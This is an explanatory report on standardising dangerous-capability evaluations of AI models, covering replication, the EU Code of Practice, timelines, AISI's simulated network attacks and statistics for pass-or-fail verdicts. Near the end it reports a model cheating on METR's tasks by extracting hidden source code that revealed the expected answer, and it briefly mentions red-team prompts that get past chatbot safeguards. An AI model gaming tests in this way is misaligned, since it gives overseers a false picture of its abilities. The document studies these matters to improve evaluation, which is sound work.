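Part 3 will cover ways to gather evidence that a system behaves as intended, including mathematical proof and simulation, according to SGS's *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026). AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3* lists it as a draft. Part 7 covers red teaming, in which testers act as adversaries and try to make a system misbehave. The project started on 15 April 2025 and is assigned to the joint working group of the two subcommittees, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. Part 8 will build on Part 7 and on ISO/IEC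 23282, a project on evaluating language-processing systems, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*.

A committee that wants to refer to a test method for dangerous capabilities will find little to use so far. Part 2 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* is available, but it is an overview. Part 7 is planned to give guidance on choosing objectives, identifying ways to attack a system, and planning and carrying out the assessment. That could help evaluators run a better test, but if Part 7 turned out to contain only recommendations, a clause that said "the developer shall follow Part 7" would give an assessor little to check. The committee would then have to write its own requirements for the steps it cared about.

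Red teaming and dangerous capability evaluations also test somewhat different things. A red team may show that a chatbot's safeguards fail when a user pretends to be a security researcher. A dangerous capability evaluation is still needed to find out whether the model can plan and carry out an attack without those safeguards. A red-teaming method can share some test records and planning with a capability evaluation, but it wouldn't replace one.

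### Repeated text and repeated testing

Clause 5.7 applies to what drafters write, so it doesn't stop anyone from carrying out a test twice. A duplicated clause confuses readers and assessors, whereas repeating an evaluation uses up weeks of experts' time and a lot of computing.

But duplicated text can cause duplicated testing. Suppose three authorities each require a cyberattack evaluation, but one specifies ten attempts, another specifies twenty, and the third specifies a different set of hacking tools. The developer may have to run three evaluations to answer one question. If all three authorities referred to the same method document, a single test report might satisfy them, and the evaluators could use the saved time for a harder test.

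A second evaluation is more valuable if an independent team runs it than if the first team repeats its own. By running the same set-up again, the first team learns how much the result varies by chance, but it also repeats any mistakes in the set-up. An independent team may notice, for example, that the model kept failing because a program it needed was not installed on its computer.

Suppose a competent team has a 70% chance of finding a dangerous ability that a model has. Adding a second, independent team with the same chance raises the probability that at least one finds it to 91%, because the ability stays hidden only if both miss it (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). Two real teams will often fall short of 91%, since people who read the same papers and use the same software tend to miss the same things. Replication is most useful if the second team chooses some of its own tools and doesn't see the first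 team's results beforehand.

Evaluators can bring in a second team to test the written procedure, in which case both teams follow it exactly. They can also let the second team improve the set-up, and the committee then learns more about the model from a higher score and less about the procedure. Evaluators should decide which they are doing before they start, or they will not know how to explain a difference between the teams' scores.

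EU law already allows for repeated tests in some cases. Naderi and colleagues explain that a notified body (an organisation that a government has authorised to assess certain products before sale) has to carry out adequate tests itself if it isn't satisfied with a provider's tests of a high-risk system. People wouldn't normally call this duplication, because the reason for the second test is doubt about the first. Repetition is wasteful when there is already a trustworthy result on the same question for the same model under the same conditions.

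### Reusing results from a "similarly safe" model

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice normally requires signatories to bring in independent external evaluators for models with systemic risk. They can skip this step for a particular risk, such as cyberattacks, if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" on that risk than a suitable older reference model. They still have to do their own assessment of that risk.

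The reference model must normally have been through the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the developer must know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards to make a comparison. This is easy for the developer's own models but usually hard for a competitor's. There must also be no other good reason to think that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

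The developer then compares the new model with the reference model. The new model must not create a materially different way for the harm to happen, and it must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. These benchmarks are standard sets of tasks that take much less time than a full evaluation. The developer must also check for known differences in design, tools or safeguards that could increase the risk, and allow a safety margin for uncertainty. If the reference model later proves unsuitable, the developer must find another one or do the work it skipped.

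The case for the exemption is strongest for small changes. A developer might release a smaller, cheaper version of a model that external evaluators studied for two months. If the smaller version is worse at every relevant task and has the same safeguards, another two months of study would probably reveal little. Few people have the skills to test models for hacking or weapons-related abilities, so it makes sense to have them test models that may be more dangerous than anything already on the market.

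The main argument against relying on a quick comparison is that it may miss the ability that matters. Two models can both solve all 40 tasks in a benchmark even though only one can carry out a long attack on a real network, because the tasks are too easy to separate them. A new model could also be weaker on average but better at using tools, which might matter more to an attacker. The Code's conditions partly address this by requiring up-to-date benchmarks and a check for known differences, but a developer can't account for a difference it hasn't found.

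Evaluation results can become outdated even if the model doesn't change. Suppose evaluators cleared the reference model in January, and in June somebody published software that made it far better at finding security flaws. The January result would no longer describe what either model can do. The developer should at least repeat part of the original evaluation on the reference model with the new software before relying on a comparison between the two models.

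A standard could adopt the exemption if it made the comparison verifiable. "The new model shall be similar to the reference model" would be too vague. The drafters could name the benchmarks, set the permitted margin and require a record of every change to the tools and safeguards. They should also require the reference model to have had a full external evaluation. Otherwise, a developer could keep comparing each new model with an exempt predecessor until the only model that had been externally tested was one that nobody used any more.

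### Screening a proposal on cyberattacks

Suppose a committee is drafting a Technical Specification for general-purpose models, and an expert proposes the following text:

"Before release, the developer shall test whether the model can reach the central server of the practice network in Annex A. The developer shall write a test plan and record the results, including the tools and computing budget given to the model. A second team shall repeat the test. The developer shall keep adequate documentation of its testing."

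The committee searches for existing standards on AI and cybersecurity and finds EN 304 223, on securing AI systems, and prEN 18282, the European draft on cybersecurity under the AI Act. Neither duplicates the proposal, because both are about protecting AI systems from attackers, while the proposal is about whether a model can attack other systems. A developer could protect its model extremely well and still release one that breaks into company networks.

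EN 18286 comes closer because it has a clause on verification and validation. A provider could meet that clause by testing whether a recruitment tool works as intended, without giving a model a practice network. The Code of Practice covers cyberattacks but leaves most details of the evaluation to the developer. A standard that specified the network, the tools and the result to record would help developers meet an existing obligation consistently, which is a normal purpose of a standard.

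The committee can now take the proposal apart and decide on each piece.

| Proposed provision | What already exists | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Write a test plan and record the results | ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 covers test documentation, and ISO/IEC 42119-2 applies the series to AI | Refer to the existing documents |
| Record the tools and computing budget | General rules on test records cover part of this | Amend the proposal so that it refers to those rules and adds only the missing details |
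| Test whether the model reaches the central server | No equivalent in the standards the committee found | Admit, if the rest of the drafting rules allow it |
| Have a second team repeat the test | No equivalent for this test | Admit as part of the test method |
| Keep adequate documentation | The provisions on the plan and records already cover this more precisely | Reject |

The last provision is worth rejecting, even though it seems harmless, because it adds a vague second standard of judgement without requiring the developer to do anything new.

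The committee can require two teams that work separately and compare their results only at the end. To stay neutral about who assesses conformity, it should not specify where the second team comes from.

"Admit" in the table means only that the provision has passed the check for duplication. The committee still has to decide how many attempts the model gets and specify the practice network in enough detail for others to build it. It should also ask the group working on Part 7 of ISO/IEC 42119 whether that document will include anything similar. If it will, the committee can offer its draft to that group, or publish its own method in the meantime and later replace it with a reference to Part 7.

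## How long do evaluations of dangerous capabilities take, and why?

A committee that admits a test of hacking ability also needs to know whether developers can finish it while the result is still useful. Dangerous capability evaluations vary widely in length. Software can put several hundred exam questions to a model in an afternoon, but one trial with human volunteers in a biology laboratory took eight weeks of sessions and was published nearly eight months after it began.

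Human task time is how long a skilled person needs for a task, and evaluators use it to measure the task's difficulty. Run time is how long the model works on the task during the test. Evaluation time is the calendar time from getting access to the model to having a result fit to base a decision on. A task that takes an expert 20 hours might take a model 10, but the evaluators might still need a month to set up the test, repeat it and interpret the result.

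### The stages of an evaluation

To test hacking ability, evaluators first build the tasks, such as a practice network and the software that records how far a model gets. They then time human experts on the tasks, or ask experts for estimates, because a decision-maker can learn little from a score of 12 steps unless somebody knows how hard those steps are.

Elicitation begins once the evaluators have the model. They then run the best set-up they have found several times, because a model may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. Software can detect whether the model reached the central server, but people often have to read the transcripts (records of what the model did) to find out why it failed. It may have refused to take part, for instance, or waited for a program that had crashed. A second team may repeat the evaluation. Finally, somebody writes the report, leaving out details that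 would help an attacker.

| Stage | How often | What makes it slow |
|---|---|---|
| Building the tasks | Once, until models master the tasks or the solutions leak | Realistic tasks need specialists and a lot of debugging |
| Measuring human task time | Once for each set of tasks | Experts are scarce, and a hard task may occupy them for days |
| Elicitation | For every model | Evaluators can't tell when they have found the best set-up |
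| Running the test | For every model | A long attempt takes hours or days, and evaluators need several attempts |
| Grading and reading transcripts | For every model | Some failures need human judgement |
| Replication | For every model whose result needs outside confirmation | The second team needs access and has to learn the set-up |
| Reporting | For every model | Reviewers check the conclusions and remove hazardous details |

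Suppose a team spends 12 weeks building a practice network, three weeks timing experts on it, and five weeks on the remaining stages. The first model takes 20 weeks to evaluate, but the second takes five because the team can reuse the network and the expert times. The difference matters for the ISO/IEC rule that claims about reliability need a known test that gives a result in a reasonably short time. A known test already has its tasks and expert times, so a committee could reasonably count only the five weeks repeated for each model.

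### Question sets

An automated question set is the quickest kind of evaluation. The evaluators' software sends each question to the model and compares the reply with the experts' answer. Two examples from biology are LAB-Bench (2024) and the Virology Capabilities Test (2025). *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes both as tests of factual knowledge and short tasks in a structured digital environment.

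The questions don't depend on each other, so the model can answer many at once. If a set had 300 questions and the model needed two minutes for each, answering them one at a time would take ten hours, but answering in batches of 50 would take 12 minutes. Elicitation and a check for refusals might add a few days. Most of the effort goes into writing good questions, which the evaluators do once.

A high score on these quick tests doesn't establish that a model would help somebody at a laboratory bench. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions in technical language, while the people whom a dangerous model might help could be novices. Unlike an expert, a novice may not know what to ask or be able to spot a wrong answer.

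The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice allows quick tests. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated ones, at set points throughout a model's life. These evaluations don't have to meet the Code's full standards of rigour. Developers then complete a full risk assessment before release.

### A simulated attack on a company network

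The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones" to test whether a model could complete a long attack without human help. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. By mid-April 2026, AISI had tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

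Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, a post on a personal blog, gives second-hand run times from AISI's paper on earlier models. The best run by Opus 4.6 lasted about ten hours, cost about $80 and completed 22 steps. It used a budget of 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. According to Bowley, those steps would take a person about six hours, so the model was slower than the human estimate. He estimates that a person would need 14 hours for the whole attack, whereas AISI's post gives 20, so human task times are evidently rough, even for a test that its makers know well.

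Run time isn't the main delay here. Ten attempts of ten hours each would take just over four days in sequence, or ten hours in parallel, and would cost about $800 in total. Bowley puts Mythos Preview's price per token at five times that of Opus 4.6, so the same number of tokens would cost roughly $4,000. In other cyber evaluations with a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid an average of about $10 per run, and always less than $60. Employing a specialist for a few weeks would usually cost more.

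AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. If the gain were five percentage points per doubling, adding 20 points to the result at 10 million tokens would take four doublings, or 160 million tokens. Evaluators cannot be sure at any budget that the next doubling would add nothing, which is one reason elicitation can take so long.

Tasks that take people longer also require more tokens from a model. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports a comparison by AISI of 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks. A task that takes a person an hour takes a model millions of tokens, and one that takes a person a week takes billions. Token use therefore grows roughly a thousandfold, while human time grows only about 40-fold, from one hour to a 40-hour working week. Under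 a fixed token budget, a model may fail the longest tasks because it runs out of tokens rather than because it lacks the skill.

In the run that Bowley describes, Opus 4.6 used 100 million tokens in ten hours. At that pace, an attempt that needed five billion tokens would take roughly three weeks. Evaluators can run ten attempts at once, but they can't easily speed up a single attempt if each step depends on the one before. Faster models, or several copies that share the work, would shorten an attempt. Without these, run time could seriously delay evaluations of week-long tasks.

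AISI's later results show how quickly such an evaluation can become outdated. A later version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, up from three. It also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten. Chance may explain part of the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview, since ten attempts is a small sample. Still, AISI concluded that later versions of a model can meaningfully change an estimate of its abilities. Now that models can finish both ranges, AISI will probably need harder ones, which will mean repeating the two "once only" stages.

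### A trial with people in a laboratory

The model works alone in both of these evaluations, but Hong and colleagues needed human participants because they wanted to know whether AI models help people with little laboratory experience. Their trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, worked without human guidance on five tasks that together represented the work of making a virus. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use AI models and the internet, and 76 to a group that could use only the internet.

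Many precautions that made the trial credible also took time. An ethics board approved the protocol, and the researchers registered their main question before the participants started. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI models. Two coordinators collected the samples and mixed them so that the graders didn't know which group had produced them.

The main result was negative, with four people in the AI group (5.2%) completing the three core tasks compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. On most tasks, people with AI access also got further through the intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely.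 The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

The trial was too small to reliably detect the effect it was designed to measure. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but both were far lower. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies or longer trials in future, so an evaluation that is inconclusive after eight weeks may need to run for longer.

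More computing power couldn't have made the trial much faster either. Participants attended an average of 37 sessions, for a total of more than 22,000 hours of human work. In the network evaluation, human time measures how hard the task is, but in this trial people are part of the test, so their time is the run time. More volunteers would make the result more precise, but they wouldn't make cells grow faster. The next trial could reuse the protocol but would need new participants, because people who have spent eight weeks in a laboratory are no longer novices.

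The models also changed during the trial. The AI group could use current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. GPT-5 became available on the 28th study day and Claude Opus 4.1 on the 35th, and Hong and colleagues gave the group access to both. The result therefore applies to a changing mix of models. Keeping the original selection would have made the experiment cleaner, but those models would have been out of date by the last session.

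The paper is dated 18 February 2026, 180 days after that session and 237 days after the first. The laboratory work took up only about a quarter of the 237 days. The remaining time would have included analysis and writing, and an advisory board had to consider the risks of publishing before it gave permission. A decision-maker with private access to the data could have acted earlier, so 237 days is an upper limit on the evaluation time, not counting the months of preparation before the first session.

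### How quickly the leading model changes

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into an index. It found that from February 2024 to June 2026, a model spent a median of about seven weeks (49 days) at the top of this index. The trial's laboratory sessions alone took 57 days, about 1.2 times as long. The trial took 237 days from the first session to publication, about 4.8 times as long as the median.

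This conversion is rough because the median doesn't show how long the longest spells lasted. If a few models stayed at the top for many months, fewer changes would fit into the same period. A model that loses first place also stays in use, sometimes for years, so a late result about it can still help the people who decide on its safeguards. The best model overall may also not be the best at hacking or biology.

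How long a result stays useful also depends on what the evaluation found. If evaluators show that a model can carry out an attack, its more capable successors probably can too, so the warning remains useful. A finding that a model gives novices little help is weaker evidence about its successors. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as an estimate of the worst case at the frontier, partly because people will get better at using AI and newer tools for biology make fewer errors.

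The seven weeks start when a model reaches the top of the index, usually soon after release. An evaluation before release uses none of this time but may delay the release. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to keep outside evaluations short, even when evaluators would learn more from longer ones.

### How much time outside evaluators get

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a taxonomy of what developers can give outside evaluators, with separate categories for access to the model, information about it, and time. Access ranges from sending prompts and reading the replies ("black-box") to full inspection and further training of the model ("white-box"). Information ranges from a short description to full reports of the developer's own tests.

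Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three access levels. The lowest combines black-box access with minimal information and might suit a minor update. The middle level allows limited inspection of the model's internal workings, provides substantial information, and might suit a model with a significant jump in capabilities. They would reserve the highest level, which provides white-box access and comprehensive information, for cases such as a step-change in capabilities or a release decision that depends on the evaluation.

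On time, their review of the evidence gives a fairly clear picture of what evaluators can do:

| Time before release | What evaluators can do | Share of seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| None | Test only the public product, after any harm may have begun | 0% |
| One week | Use existing tools and public benchmarks to look for obvious problems | 14% |
| Three weeks | Do more of the same, usually without time to design new tests or repeat failed ones | 43% |
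| 20 business days or more | Design, adapt and debug tests, try more ways to elicit abilities and repeat runs | 57% or more |

Charnock and colleagues assume that the number of staff stays the same, so more days mean more hours of expert work. A developer could also help by giving evaluators the documentation and practice access before the final model is ready. But extra staff can't always make up for having fewer days, because evaluators have to see the first results before deciding what to try next.

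In practice, evaluators have had much less than 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues found from Anthropic's system cards (the reports that accompany its models) that outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They specify that AISI and Apollo Research, another evaluation organisation, had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5. Both models are from 2025 and from one developer, so these times may not be typical of what evaluators get now.

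### The Code's 20 business days

Appendix 3.4 of the European Commission's final *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) commits signatories to giving evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results, "as appropriate" for the risk and the method. For example, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods, according to the Code. Appendix 3.5 extends the provision to independent external evaluators.

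The figure is therefore not a fixed minimum. Charnock and colleagues write at one point that the Code requires at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which is stronger than the wording of the appendix. A developer that allowed ten days wouldn't automatically break its commitment, but it would need a good explanation, such as that the method was simple and the evaluators had used it many times. The commitment to appropriate time is hard to verify because the appendix gives the number that would make it verifiable only as an example.

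Twenty business days may even be too short for what the Code expects of evaluators. Under Appendix 3.2, elicitation must at least match what the relevant attackers could do. The Code doesn't specify how long those attackers would work, but its provision on protecting models from theft describes a hostile group as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months on one operation. If such a group spent four months trying to misuse a model, it would put in 40 person-months of work. An evaluation team would need 40 people to match this in 20 business days, unless it had better tools or access.

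Microsoft objected to provisions of this kind while the Code was still in draft. Its German subsidiary sent comments titled *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft* to the economics ministry on 10 February 2025, according to the German parliament's register of lobbyists (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2025). In them, Microsoft argued that giving evaluators sufficient time, engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access went "far beyond the still-evolving norms". It preferred that the Code recognise other forms of outside scrutiny after release, such as rewards for people who report flaws.

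Microsoft's second paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, asked for the Code to encourage external assessment instead of requiring it. It argued that the AI Act lets developers choose between internal and external testing, that there are few qualified assessors, and that the science of evaluation is too young to guarantee that their tests are valid. EuroISPA's *Joint Industry Statement* (May 2025) also listed mandatory third-party involvement among the draft's unnecessarily burdensome requirements.

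Charnock and colleagues address the same burdens, though they don't answer Microsoft directly. They accept that longer evaluations tie up a developer's staff and may delay a release. They think developers can reduce the work by following common protocols and appointing one person to coordinate with the evaluators, and can protect secrets through temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements. They also cite AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* to support the view that more time would lead to clearer conclusions. They suggest that the benefits may outweigh the burdens, since companies often arrange outside evaluations voluntarily. That argument is weaker for long evaluations, because a company that volunteers for a one-week evaluation hasn't shown that it would find a four-week one worthwhile.

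The two sides largely agree about the facts but disagree about whether the Code should follow current practice or go beyond it. If evaluators usually get a week, an expectation of four weeks exceeds current practice, as Microsoft argued. But current practice is a poor guide to how long it takes to find dangerous abilities, because release schedules partly determined that practice. Scrutiny after release can catch what evaluators missed, but by then attackers may have the model too.

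Microsoft's point about the shortage of assessors is harder to dismiss. The experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to about five to 15 companies. Suppose ten companies each released three new models a year, and each model needed an outside evaluation for all four risks the Code specifies: weapons such as biological and chemical ones, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. At four weeks each, those 120 evaluations would occupy ten specialist teams for 48 weeks a year, compared with two or three teams if each took one week.

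Under the final Code, a developer that searches early and still can't appoint a qualified evaluator may go ahead without one, but must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models would also reduce the number of evaluations. Even so, the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the practice of eight developers, including Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, with the provisions on outside evaluators, so the Code's expectations are already a benchmark for companies well beyond Europe.

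## Can a slow evaluation give a pass-or-fail verdict?

Evaluators with a year to test a model might still be unable to decide whether it passes. To give a verdict, they have to generalise from a limited number of runs and assume that their set-up brought out the model's full ability. They also need a rule for what counts as a success, which extra time doesn't provide.

### How many failed attempts are enough?

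Suppose a model has the same probability p of success in every attempt, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no effect on the others. The model fails a single attempt with probability 1 − p, and n attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If evaluators see n failures and no success, they can rule out any value of p that would have made this result very unlikely. At 95% confidence, "very unlikely" means a probability of 5% or less:

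(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

To find n, take the natural logarithm of both sides and divide by ln(1 − p). That logarithm is negative, so the inequality changes direction:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a success rate of 5%, this is −2.996 divided by −0.0513, or 58.4, so the evaluators need 59 attempts. The table shows how many attempts they need for other rates, and how long those attempts would take if each lasted 20 hours and the evaluators ran ten at once.

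| Success rate to rule out | Attempts needed, all of them failures | Run time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 2.5 days |
| 5% or more | 59 | 5 days |
| 1% or more | 299 | 25 days |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | 250 days |

The time required is manageable in the first three rows. A laboratory with enough computers could run all 299 attempts at once and finish in 20 hours. One of the long runs on AISI's practice network reportedly cost $80, and at that price all 299 would cost about $24,000.

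Choosing a row is harder. An attacker who makes n attempts, each with probability p of success, has a probability of 1 − (1 − p)^n of succeeding at least once. If p is 1%, a group has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 299. A run of failures is therefore reassuring mainly about attackers who will try far fewer times than the evaluators did. Real attackers can't always try again, since a failed attempt may alert the company, but a committee needs some estimate of how many times they would try before it can set a limit.

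The formula also depends heavily on the assumption that runs are independent. METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI models work on their own, tested GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the model always succeeded at about a third of these tasks, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Evaluators who ran one of the always-failed tasks 299 times could have concluded that the model's success rate was below 1%, even though it could do about half of the similar tasks. Repeated runs of one task measure how consistent a model is at that task, so evaluators need more tasks to learn how far its ability extends.

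A fault in the set-up has a similar effect. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the evaluators forgot to install a program the model needs, so every attempt will fail. The chance of wrongly clearing a capable model is then at least 10%, however many attempts they run.

Developers have often made fewer attempts than the table calls for. The Future of Life Institute collected what eight developers published about elicitation for models from 2025. Anthropic reported five attempts for long virology tasks, OpenAI reported 12 for hacking challenges, and Google DeepMind reported between ten and 50 in its cybersecurity evaluations. The other five reported nothing. If a model failed a task five times out of five, evaluators could rule out only success rates above 45%. Twelve failures out of 12 would lower that threshold to 22%, and 50 out of 50 would lower it to 6%. The developers used many tasks,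 which partly makes up for the small number of attempts at each. Outside evaluators who can test only the public product may be worse off. Charnock and colleagues point out that limits on how quickly these evaluators can send requests may keep them from getting statistically significant results.

### Three out of ten and six out of ten

Ten attempts can settle little about a model's success rate. On AISI's simulated corporate network, the version of Claude Mythos Preview in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and the newer checkpoint in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* completed it in six of ten. The success rate appears to have doubled, but with so few attempts the difference could be due to chance.

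An exact binomial interval gives the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with such a result. For three successes in ten, the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65%. The lower limit is the true rate at which three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer would be equally rare. For six successes in ten, the interval runs from about 26% to 88%.

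Both results are compatible with any rate between 26% and 65%. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two rates are equal, so a direct comparison is better. If the checkpoints had the same true success rate, chance alone would divide their nine successes at least as unevenly as three and six about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint may well be better, and its success on AISI's second network, which the earlier one failed to complete, is separate evidence for this. But ten runs of each checkpoint on the first network are too few to establish that it is better. AISI would need between 40 and 50 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 30% and 60%.

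This would matter a lot if a standard set its limit in the middle. Under a rule that a model must succeed in fewer than five of ten attempts, the earlier checkpoint passes and the newer one fails. The rule is objective in the sense that any assessor can count the successes. But a model with a true success rate of 45% would pass about half the time, so two competent laboratories could easily reach opposite verdicts on it without either making a mistake.

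Evaluators can learn more from each run by recording how far the model got. A decision-maker learns more from the earlier checkpoint's average of 22 steps out of 32 than from "three out of ten". But a committee would have to decide how many steps are too many, and an attacker who completes 22 steps hasn't taken over the network.

### The limits of testing for flight software

Engineers face a much harder version of this problem with software that controls an aircraft, because the acceptable failure rate is so low. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center considered a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Their formula for the chance of at least one failure in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same formula as for the attacker who keeps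 trying. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs every second.

A system that barely met this requirement would fail about once in ten billion hours. An engineer testing one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years, and a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate. Butler and Finelli note that such systems are usually too expensive for testers to use more than ten copies.

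They also examined several possible shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears, measure how quickly failures become rarer, and extrapolate. For one program in their data, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take 340,000 years. Another is to test faster than real time, which helps when a system rarely receives an input. If one input arrived each month and testing it took a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough, but flight control systems receive inputs far more often.

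Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions processed a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict, presumably because programmers find the same things difficult. Engineers can't establish independence for a highly reliable system by testing either. They might run the versions for 100 years without seeing a joint failure, even if joint failures were a thousand times more common than they had assumed.

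Engineers therefore have to rely on evidence other than a measured failure rate. They can prove mathematically that a program matches its specification, or build in separate versions to catch each other's errors. Butler and Finelli argue that engineers have to choose between these methods by extrapolating or by reasoning about the design, since no feasible experiment could show which works better at such low failure rates. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

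Ashmore (2014) is somewhat more optimistic in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*. He shows that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case. But he doubts this is practical in every case, so he expects standards not to make it an explicit objective. He also warns that where quantification is possible, a developer who only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

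An AI committee doesn't need to copy the one-in-a-billion figure, and testing can check limits of 5% or 1%. But a requirement that a model "cannot" do something sets the limit at zero, which is stricter than the aircraft requirement. If p is zero, ln(1 − p) is also zero, and no number of attempts is enough to show that the model meets the requirement.

### Why failures are harder to interpret than successes

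A single success is enough to show that a model can reach the central server under the test conditions, provided that the recording is sound and the model hadn't seen the solution beforehand. AISI's networks had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alerts, so the results don't establish that it could take over a well-defended company.

A model may fail an evaluation because of the set-up, such as the computing budget, rather than its own limits. AISI's set of shorter hacking tasks includes six that would take an expert more than eight hours, and AISI normally limits a model to 2.5 million tokens per task. Under this limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth on every attempt too. The model itself had not changed, so a verdict based on the first result would have reflected the token limit.

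The software used to run an evaluation can also change the result. In January, METR (2026) moved its evaluations from Vivaria to Inspect and ran five models on the same tasks in both. Two of the models, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher in Vivaria. METR found the differences fairly small, but they appeared even though a careful team was trying to keep everything else the same.

AISI's second network, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview didn't complete the attack, but AISI warned that this didn't necessarily show the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck at an earlier stage, on ordinary office computers. The newer checkpoint later succeeded. This doesn't prove that the earlier one could have, since the model had changed, but a certificate that Mythos Preview was incapable of the attack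 would have had to be withdrawn within weeks.

Evaluators can narrow down the explanations for a failure. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving them access to a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, so that they can tell a refusal from a lack of ability. Evaluators could also test a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Even with both, they wouldn't know how much better a well-funded attacker would do. In 2024, AISI wrote that it was a long way from being able to claim that it could get as much from a model as a motivated attacker could. It also considered the science too new for outside evaluations to certify a system as safe. Both evaluation methods and attackers' tools have improved since then.

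### One set of runs, three results

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a success, and this can matter more than the number of runs. METR (2026) had this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's time horizon by giving it tasks of many lengths, measured by how long they take humans, and fitting a curve to the results. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

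GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in more of its runs than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as improving the score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways from the same runs.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
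|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

If a standard had set a 48-hour limit, GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed by the usual method and failed by the other two. METR didn't regard any of the figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, but it based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was a reasonable expert judgement, but another assessor could not reproduce it by following a written method.

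The right way to score cheating depends on the purpose of the test. A model that copies a hidden answer hasn't shown that it can write the program, so failing it seems fair in a programming test. In a hacking test, finding an unintended way in is close to the skill that worries people. Suppose a model reaches the central server through a mistake in the evaluators' software. A real attacker would use such a mistake, but a real company might not have made it. The test method has to specify how to score such cases before the runs begin, or the developer and the evaluator will argue about them once they know which answer they would prefer.

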